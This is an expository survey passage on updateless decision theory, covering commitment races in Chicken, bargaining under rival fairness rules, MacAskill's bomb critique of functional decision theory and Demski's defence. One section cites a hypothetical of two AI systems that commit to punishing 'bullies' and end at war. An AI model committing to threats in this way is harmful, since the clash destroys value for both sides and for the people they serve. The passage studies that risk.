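For example, suppose Alice thinks there is a 5% chance that Bob is *stubborn* and will dare no matter what she does. Otherwise, he is *responsive* and will choose the best reply to her policy. If she commits to daring now, she expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. If she instead works out Bob's move and responds to it, a responsive Bob will foresee this and dare, as a stubborn Bob would anyway, so she gets −1. By her current beliefs, she should be willing to give up as much as 1.45 to avoid thinking about Bob's move any further. For much the same reason, the updateful agent in the covered-coin game would pay up to $450 not to look, though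 Alice has to avoid a line of thought rather than an observation.

Demski describes updateless agents in this position as being in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each wants to set the rules before the other does, but it also wants to understand how the other will react, which requires learning about the other.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may crash because they commit before they are wise enough to do it well. They would all benefit from learning more first, but each can gain by committing a little earlier than the rest. He once resolved to be updateless himself, soon after hearing of the idea, and was later glad that he had no way to bind himself.

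### Whether updateless agents need to race

StrivingForLegibility, the reader who suggested sandboxes to Soto, thought that updateless agents shouldn't get into commitment races. As this reader understood it, agents race only when learning about each other's commitments would leave them worse off, and an updateless agent has no reason to fear information. If Alice finds out that Bob has committed to daring, she doesn't have to swerve. She may even exist only in Bob's imagination, where he is using her to predict how the real Alice would react. If so, her refusal to swerve could stop him from committing.

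Yudkowsky, who holds that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, had given Kokotajlo a similar answer. He used the Ultimatum game, in which two players can share $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing if they don't. Yudkowsky considers $5 each fair. If the other player insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5. If the demand is $9, the probability is slightly below 5/9. The other player would therefore do better to ask for $5, and committing early to an unfair demand doesn't change that.

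Whenever Yudkowsky meets such a player, he could get $4 for certain by accepting the $6 demand, but his policy gets him only about $3.33 on average. An updateful agent would take the $4. Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only among agents that react foolishly to anyone who seems committed.

Another reader doubted that one updateless agent could commit before another. The reader argued that an agent calculating its decision is only discovering what it was always going to do, so it makes no difference who finishes first. Soto agreed that there is already a fact about what each agent will do, but replied that neither agent knows it while it is still thinking. If Alice believes that her choice will affect Bob's, perhaps because he is simulating her, she can still have a reason to stop thinking and dare.

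### How often Alice has to refuse

StrivingForLegibility proposed a policy for Chicken. Alice first tries to agree with Bob on a fair coin toss to decide who dares and who swerves, which gives each of them an expected payoff of 0. If she discovers that Bob has already committed to daring, she dares often enough that he would have done better to accept the coin toss.

Let d be the probability that she dares in that case. Bob then expects

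(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−10) = 1 − 11d.

This is below 0 if d is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. If Alice dares 10% of the time, Bob expects −0.1, so he would regret his commitment. Alice expects 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9, compared with −1 if she always swerved. Bob doesn't need to predict whether she will dare on a given day, as long as he knows how often she does.

She could dare less often if crashes were worse. If each driver lost 100 in a crash instead of 10, any d above 1/101 would be enough. But this wouldn't reduce what she loses by following her policy. At the threshold, she loses 9/11, or about 0.82, more by refusing than she would by swerving when the loss from a crash is 10, and 99/101, or about 0.98, more when it is 100.

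If every Bob were responsive, Alice would never suffer this loss. But a stubborn Bob dares whatever her policy is, so the value of her policy depends on how likely she thinks she is to meet one. The table gives her expected payoffs for three policies she could follow when Bob has committed to daring. Under the second policy, she offers the coin toss first. A responsive Bob dares if he knows she will always swerve, accepts the coin toss if he knows she will dare 10% of the time, and swerves if he knows she will always dare.

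| Alice's policy if Bob is committed to daring | 5% chance that Bob is stubborn | 30% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dare 10% of the time | −0.095 | −0.57 | −1.33 |
| Always dare | +0.45 | −2.3 | −6.7 |

Of the three policies, always daring is best if the chance that Bob is stubborn is below about 11%, the 10% policy is best between about 11% and 53%, and always swerving is best above that. Depending on its prior, an updateless agent may therefore follow StrivingForLegibility's advice, give in completely, or join the race.

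This is essentially Soto's answer. He shared the intuition that an agent shouldn't always give way, but he didn't think any rule for refusing could be right for every prior. If Alice and Bob each think there is a 5% chance that the other is stubborn, both will commit to always daring. Each expects to gain 0.45, but both lose 10. If Alice's prior is 30% and Bob's is 5%, Bob still commits to daring, and Alice dares 10% of the time. On average, Bob then gets −0.1 and Alice gets −1.9, although the coin toss would have been better for both. Alice's policy would have deterred Bob if he had known about it, but he committed before finding out.

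Open-minded updatelessness might help an agent that had never thought of stubborn drivers, but Alice and Bob both know about them and disagree only about how common they are.

### When both sides think they are being fair

Agents can also disagree about which demands to refuse. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

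To see how the two rules can differ, suppose Alice and Bob have to share $100, and Alice has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each, because this maximises the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two-thirds of the most they could use, about $33 for Alice and $67 for Bob. If Alice insists on the first split and Bob on the second, they ask for about $117 between them and get nothing.

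Yudkowsky's method would reduce the losses from this clash but not prevent it. If Bob asks for $67 and Alice thinks he should get $50, she agrees slightly less than three-quarters of the time. On average, she gets about $25 and he gets about $50. Over a quarter of the time they both get nothing, even though neither was trying to exploit the other. Bob might do better to ask for $50, but he may have resolved not to give in to what he sees as bullying. Soto adds that a player might go further and punish anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from its own.

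A commenter on Kokotajlo's post made a similar objection to agents that refuse on principle to be exploited. Their opponents may have adopted equally firm rules against compromise for the same reason. Kokotajlo largely agreed. No one can profit by threatening an agent that never gives in, but an opponent that has already committed to a threat may carry it out anyway.

The commenter thought the most promising response was to make failed bargaining less harmful, using "safe Pareto improvements". In Chicken, for instance, the drivers could agree beforehand that if both dare, each will pay a fine worth −3 instead of crashing. This leaves neither driver worse off, provided the agreement doesn't lead either to dare more often. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on such arrangements in April 2026.

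### Whether advanced AI systems would coordinate

These writers disagree about how well very capable AI systems would handle such conflicts. Yudkowsky invented a forerunner of updateless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to end up with a bad outcome. He expects a similar solution for commitment races, but acknowledged that he was describing what a solution should look like and had no way to derive one.

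Soto thinks it is less than 50% likely that most superintelligent systems could easily avoid commitment races. Greater intelligence helps with a fixed task, such as beating a human at Go, but not with beating a copy of oneself, because the copy improves too. Bargaining may be more like playing against a copy, since smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to get a larger share.

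Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He also worries that AI systems that learn from people, or defer to them, would handle threats as badly as people often do. Kokotajlo is more hopeful and expects AI systems to coordinate better than humans, but he still considers the risk serious enough to make it one of his main priorities.

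Kokotajlo also suggests that an agent could choose what order to learn things in. It would keep thinking about most subjects, including the general theory of bargaining, but put off thinking about what particular rivals might do until it had adopted a good way of dealing with them. Unlike policy selection, this lets the agent decide what to think about as well as for how long. Soto agrees that agents might learn which kinds of thought are usually safe, but doesn't expect a simple boundary between these and the rest. An agent studying bargaining in general could still work out what its rivals will do before it has adopted a good way of dealing with them.

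## Whether the earlier standpoint should bind at all

An agent has a reason to ignore Omega's coin, or to put off thinking about its rivals, only if it still has some reason to follow the plan that looked best beforehand. If it has no such reason, it can learn everything and use all of it, but it has to accept that predictors and rivals will sometimes treat it worse as a result.

### A bomb in an open box

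In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) uses an extreme example to argue against following the earlier plan. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, is closely related to updateless decision theory.

The last person in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor's failure rate was one in a trillion trillion. The predictor left a note explaining that she had predicted "right" and so had put the bomb in the left box.

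MacAskill thinks the person should clearly pay the $100. He appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best result. Functional decision theory has her take the left box and die. If dying is as bad for her as losing D dollars, then by the prior, a policy of taking the left box has an expected cost of D/10²⁴ dollars, and a policy of taking the right box costs about $100. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless D is above 10²⁶.

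Paying Omega on Heads also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, though only $100 is at stake. The principle rests on the assumption that an act's value depends only on its consequences in the world the agent knows it is in, and an updateless agent rejects this. So the principle alone can't settle the dispute, but many people will find it easier to give up updatelessness than to take the box with the bomb.

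One reader noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, it would take that box. What the person does on seeing a bomb then matters only if the predictor made a mistake, so an updateless agent also pays the $100 and lives. So the example works only if the simulation saw a bomb too.

### Predicting later choices, or keeping to a plan

Philosophers distinguish several ways an agent can choose when it has to act more than once. A *naive* chooser adopts the plan that looks best and assumes it will follow through. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will do at each later point, starting with the last, and then picks the best plan it would actually carry out. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it.

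Suppose each of them hears about Omega's offer before the toss, and someone is selling a $50 device that forces its owner to pay if the coin lands Heads.

| Chooser | Plan before the toss | Act on Heads | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pay | Refuses | $0 |
| Sophisticated, without the device | Refuse | Refuses | $0 |
| Sophisticated, with the device | Pay | Pays | $400 |
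| Resolute, without the device | Pay | Pays | $450 |

The sophisticated chooser never abandons a plan, so it is dynamically consistent in the philosophers' sense. It would still buy the device at any price below $450, because the device changes what it will do on Heads, and Omega responds to that. In Nesov's version of the mugging, the chooser hears of the offer only after the toss, when it is too late to buy the device.

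Dai pointed out that a sophisticated chooser would also rewrite itself to pay if it could. Soto said he had meant something similar by instability. He calls a decision theory stable if it always acts as its resolute version would.

The commenter who raised sophisticated choice thought this argument assumed its conclusion. If "unstable" just means "different from the resolute version", the label gives no independent reason to be resolute. A sophisticated chooser can agree that the device is worth buying and still see no reason to pay Omega if they don't have the device.

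Edward McClennen set out resolute choice in 1990, and later philosophers, including David Gauthier in 1997, have interpreted it in different ways. On one reading, resoluteness is an ability to bind oneself by making up one's mind. A resolute chooser can then do for free what the $50 device does, and needn't disagree with the sophisticated chooser about what an unbound agent should do. On another reading, adopting a plan can change what it is rational for the agent to do later.

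Even the second reading doesn't obviously cover Nesov's version, because the agent in that version never adopted a plan. An updateless agent pays anyway, since it only needs to know which plan would have been best. It therefore gives the earlier standpoint more authority than a resolute chooser needs to give it.

### Using everything

Soto reports that the philosopher Daniel Herrmann would drop talk of counterfactuals entirely and be completely updateful. Such an agent refuses to pay on Heads. It doesn't think it has let down a self that saw Tails, because no such self exists. It also doesn't need a selection rule, since it acts on everything it has learned.

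Soto suggests that updateful agents might also survive longer. He compares the two kinds of agent to two kinds of gambler. Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and can repeatedly make an even-money bet that she has a 60% chance of winning. If she stakes everything each time, her expected wealth after ten bets is about $619, but there is a 99.4% chance that she has nothing. If she stakes a fifth of her money each time, as the Kelly rule for long-run growth recommends, her expected wealth is only about $148, but she never goes broke.

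A driver who always dares in Chicken is a little like the first gambler, because how she fares depends entirely on her early beliefs about the other drivers. An updateful driver avoids crashes by responding to what the others do, but drivers who commit first can exploit her repeatedly, and she may lose most of what she has that way. Soto doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger.

### Updating on calculations but not observations

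An agent could also let the earlier standpoint bind it for only some kinds of information. One of Soto's readers proposed updating on every calculation but on no observations. This agent pays Omega when Omega flips a coin, because it doesn't update on seeing Heads, but refuses when Omega instead uses a digit of pi that the agent has calculated to be odd.

The reader liked this rule because it never penalises clear thinking. An agent that follows it doesn't stick to a policy it chose before it had thought, so the reader expected commitment races to end reasonably. The agent could still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that are common in the real world.

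"Never" seems too strong. Suppose the agent is about to play Omega's digit game and still thinks odd and even are equally likely. It expects $450 if it doesn't compute the digit and $0 if it does, since it would then refuse on odd, so it has a reason not to compute it. The reader accepted that the rule does badly in a world full of such games, but couldn't see why they would be common. If they came up, the agent could bind itself in advance, for instance by building another agent to play for it.

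Soto replied that the agent would have to bind itself before it had thought much, so it might do this badly. The reader had meant the idea only as a partial solution and was willing to lose some value.

Soto's first objection was that calculations and observations may not be sharply distinct. He cited W. V. Quine, who argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" that there is no clean boundary between truths that depend on meaning alone and truths that depend on facts. For example, someone who reads a digit of pi off a calculator's screen learns a mathematical result by observation.

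The reader answered that one can define an agent with a prior over possible universes and a channel that brings in its observations. Anything it works out internally counts as calculation. This separates observation from calculation, but it makes the agent's choice depend on how it learned the digit. The agent pays Omega if it reads "odd" on a screen but refuses if it works out the same result itself.

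Another commenter instead asked whether a reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out the information without looking at anything. Such a reasoner could work out any digit of pi but would still have to look at a coin, so the digit counts as a calculation even when the agent reads it off a screen. Soto was willing to suppose that all the agents that matter would classify information in the same way. The reader wasn't sure the agents had to agree, because they could talk about the borderline cases.

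Soto's second objection worries him more. Even if everyone draws the same line, some agents may not update on calculations because they think they can gain by ignoring them. In Chicken, if Bob commits to daring before thinking about Alice, and she works this out and swerves, he gains by not following the rule. Soto would follow it if he were very sure that everyone else would. He doubts they would, because agents may start with very different priors and commit early, though he thinks almost all deliberation is probably safe.

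The reader asked why it would matter if a few agents were updateless about logic, and wanted a bargaining example where this was useful. Soto's examples seemed to the reader to show that it leads to terrible decisions. Soto was short of time and did not pursue the question. Chicken partly answers it, since Bob profits from his commitment when he meets Alice. But two drivers like Bob crash, so the example also supports the reader's impression.

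### Acts and policies as different questions

MacAskill suspects that functional decision theory is "not playing the same game" as causal and evidential decision theory. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which someone follows when choosing. In chess, the criterion for winning is to checkmate the other king first, but a player needs other rules to get there, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He thinks causal and evidential decision theory are criteria for judging acts, while functional decision theory's supporters mostly seem to be asking which procedure would serve an agent best.

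He proposes judging acts, rules and kinds of person separately, each by its expected effects. His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Defecting may be the right act, but a cooperator may be the right kind of person to be, for instance if other people can recognize cooperators and offer them more opportunities. In that case, someone with the right character will sometimes cooperate when defecting is the right act.

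MacAskill adds that the best procedure depends on the world the agent lives in. If people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, an agent would do better to follow another theory. He also expects the best procedure to consist mostly of rough rules, since no brain could do the calculations these theories require.

Cole Wyeth makes a similar distinction in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*. An action theory is about choosing the best act, and a policy theory is about choosing the best policy when the environment may read that policy directly. An agent theory is about how best to build a physical agent, given the limits on its computing power. Wyeth wants to know which of these will help people build and understand AI. He finds many practical uses for action theory and knows of none for policy theory. He is fairly convinced that functional decision theory is correct where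 it applies, but thinks it rarely does better than causal decision theory unless the agents are simple programs that others can copy perfectly.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) takes the stricter view that questions about desirable dispositions, or about how to program an AI, are interesting but don't belong to decision theory. One reply called this "tendentious" and accused the author of trying to win the argument by definition.

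The "different questions" view implies two verdicts about the learn-then-select procedure. Before the toss, an agent that can choose its selection rule should choose one that ignores Heads. After seeing Heads, an agent that never adopted such a rule should use that information and refuse to pay. These verdicts are compatible, so they create no dilemma for a theory of acts. But updateless decision theorists still reject the second verdict, because they think that even an agent that never adopted the rule should pay.

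### Decision problems as tests of whole procedures

Demski rejects this reconciliation in *Coherent care*, an essay for friends who aren't convinced by updateless decision theory. From conversations with Herrmann, he understands Herrmann's view to be much like MacAskill's. Demski argues that such views treat decision theory as advice to someone already in a particular position, with certain beliefs and available acts. He calls this position a *decision-point* and thinks a decision problem has to include more than that.

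His main example is Transparent Newcomb, in which both boxes are transparent and Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small one after seeing the large one full. Once the agent sees money in both boxes, it gets more by taking both.

But an updateful agent will never reach that decision-point if Omega predicts perfectly, because Omega will have left the large box empty. (Demski sometimes has the agent leave the small box even when the large one is empty. As a commenter pointed out, it would gain nothing by this in the version above. It could gain in a variant he mentions, where Omega considers what the agent would do on seeing an empty box.)

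Demski therefore defines a decision problem as a function that takes in a whole decision procedure and returns what happens, including the payoff. The result can depend on what the procedure would do at several decision-points, some of which Omega only imagines, but not on the procedure's source code. A good procedure has a high average payoff across a broad range of problems.

Some well-known problems fail as tests of this kind. In the Smoking Lesion, a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, and smoking does no harm. A causal decision theorist who enjoys smoking will smoke. But if everyone in the population reasons this way, they all smoke whether or not they have the lesion, and smoking is no longer correlated with cancer. So a causal decision theorist who knows how they will choose can't believe both that the statistics are right and that they apply to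 people like them. Demski thinks it is unfair to give a procedure false beliefs and then count the result against it.

Demski calls a problem *observation-calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs it gives the procedure after each observation match the true probabilities given that observation. The beliefs have to match only for observations that have some chance of occurring, so a problem can still qualify if Omega imagines an agent seeing a full box that will never exist. By this standard, Transparent Newcomb is a fair test of an updateful agent, and the Smoking Lesion isn't a fair test of a causal decision theorist. If these are the right tests, and average payoff is the right score, updateless decision theory does best. Demski concludes that the two sides are then answering the same question.

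A second standard, more favourable to updateful agents, requires an agent's beliefs to be accurate across all the times Omega consults it, including the imagined ones. In the mugging, Omega needs the agent's response to Heads however the coin lands, either to collect the money after Heads or to make its prediction after Tails. An agent that sees what looks like Heads, and counts both cases equally, should think there is a 1/2 chance that it is only part of Omega's prediction. Paying is then worth 1/2 × (−$100) + 1/2 × $1,000 = $450, so an updateful agent pays too, provided it cares about the money the real agent gets.

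Demski dislikes that this standard needs a view about how to count imagined agents. He thinks the first standard probably covers more cases, but could imagine coming to believe they are equally general.

Someone who separates acts from policies can reply that scoring procedures by their average payoff is still a way of evaluating policies. Demski had given MacAskill a similar argument in 2019, writing that nobody should pose a decision problem without a way of putting agents into it. In the bomb example, a procedure that takes the left box usually saves $100 and kills its owner about once in 10²⁴ runs. MacAskill asks what the owner should do in that one run, where her average payoff over the others won't help her.

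David Lewis, who defended causal decision theory, objected to restricting decision theory to agents that know themselves fully, because he wanted a theory that could also advise partly rational agents. Demski answers that a designer wouldn't put such flaws into an agent on purpose. He accepts that real agents can be badly mistaken, and would eventually like to replace calibration with an account of how agents learn.

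### The unity of an agent

Demski also argues from what agents are like. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. An agent's parts mostly work together in this way, and he thinks its decisions should too. Good advice therefore shouldn't set one of an agent's decisions against another.

A procedure fails one test he considers if some other procedure would be better from the viewpoint of at least one decision-point and no worse from any other. If Omega plays two muggings with the same coin but the sides reversed, an agent that refuses in both fails the test, because it would gain by paying in both however the coin lands. Refusing in a single mugging passes, though, because paying would make the agent $100 worse off from the viewpoint of the decision-point where it has seen Heads.

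Demski accepts that an agent could reasonably refuse in the single case. As in Geometric UDT, he lets the agent be uncertain about what it cares about, and the result of the coin toss can be part of that uncertainty. An agent might want good results in the real world, whichever world that turns out to be, rather than in the one Omega describes. At the extremes, an agent that treats every fact as bearing on what it cares about is fully updateful, and one that is certain what it cares about is fully updateless. Demski says he hasn't worked out the details.

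Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) also appeal to coherence in *The philosopher's paradox*. They argue that a rational person's intentions fit together over time, and compare this to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through to be effective. They use this to defend taking only one box in Newcomb's problem.

Coherence over time gives an agent some reason to keep a plan it has made, but less reason to pay in the mugging, where it made no plan and the beneficiary is a self that never existed. An updateful agent can coordinate with its actual future selves and still refuse Omega. To persuade such an agent to pay, Demski would have to show that its unity extends to selves in worlds it has ruled out, and his own account lets an agent deny this.

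### Where the prior comes from

Demski also concedes that updateless decision theory, unlike its rivals, needs the agent's prior. Causal and evidential decision theory can recommend an act from the decision-point alone, although causal decision theory also needs information about causes. An updateless agent can't get its prior from its present beliefs or from the decision problem.

For example, two agents in Omega's game who have both computed that the digit is odd are now equally certain of it, so both should refuse to pay under an updateful theory. Under an updateless theory, the agent whose prior for "odd" was 50% should pay and the one whose prior was 95% should refuse, so their present beliefs alone don't determine which should pay.

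This matters little if the agent comes with a prior, as in many Bayesian models. Demski thinks it matters more when an agent's concepts change, because its earlier beliefs may not have covered the possibilities it now considers. He also thinks it is an open question which mathematical truths a prior should include. As one solution, he suggests that the agent keep its prior alongside its posterior, which would lead to a form of open-minded updatelessness.
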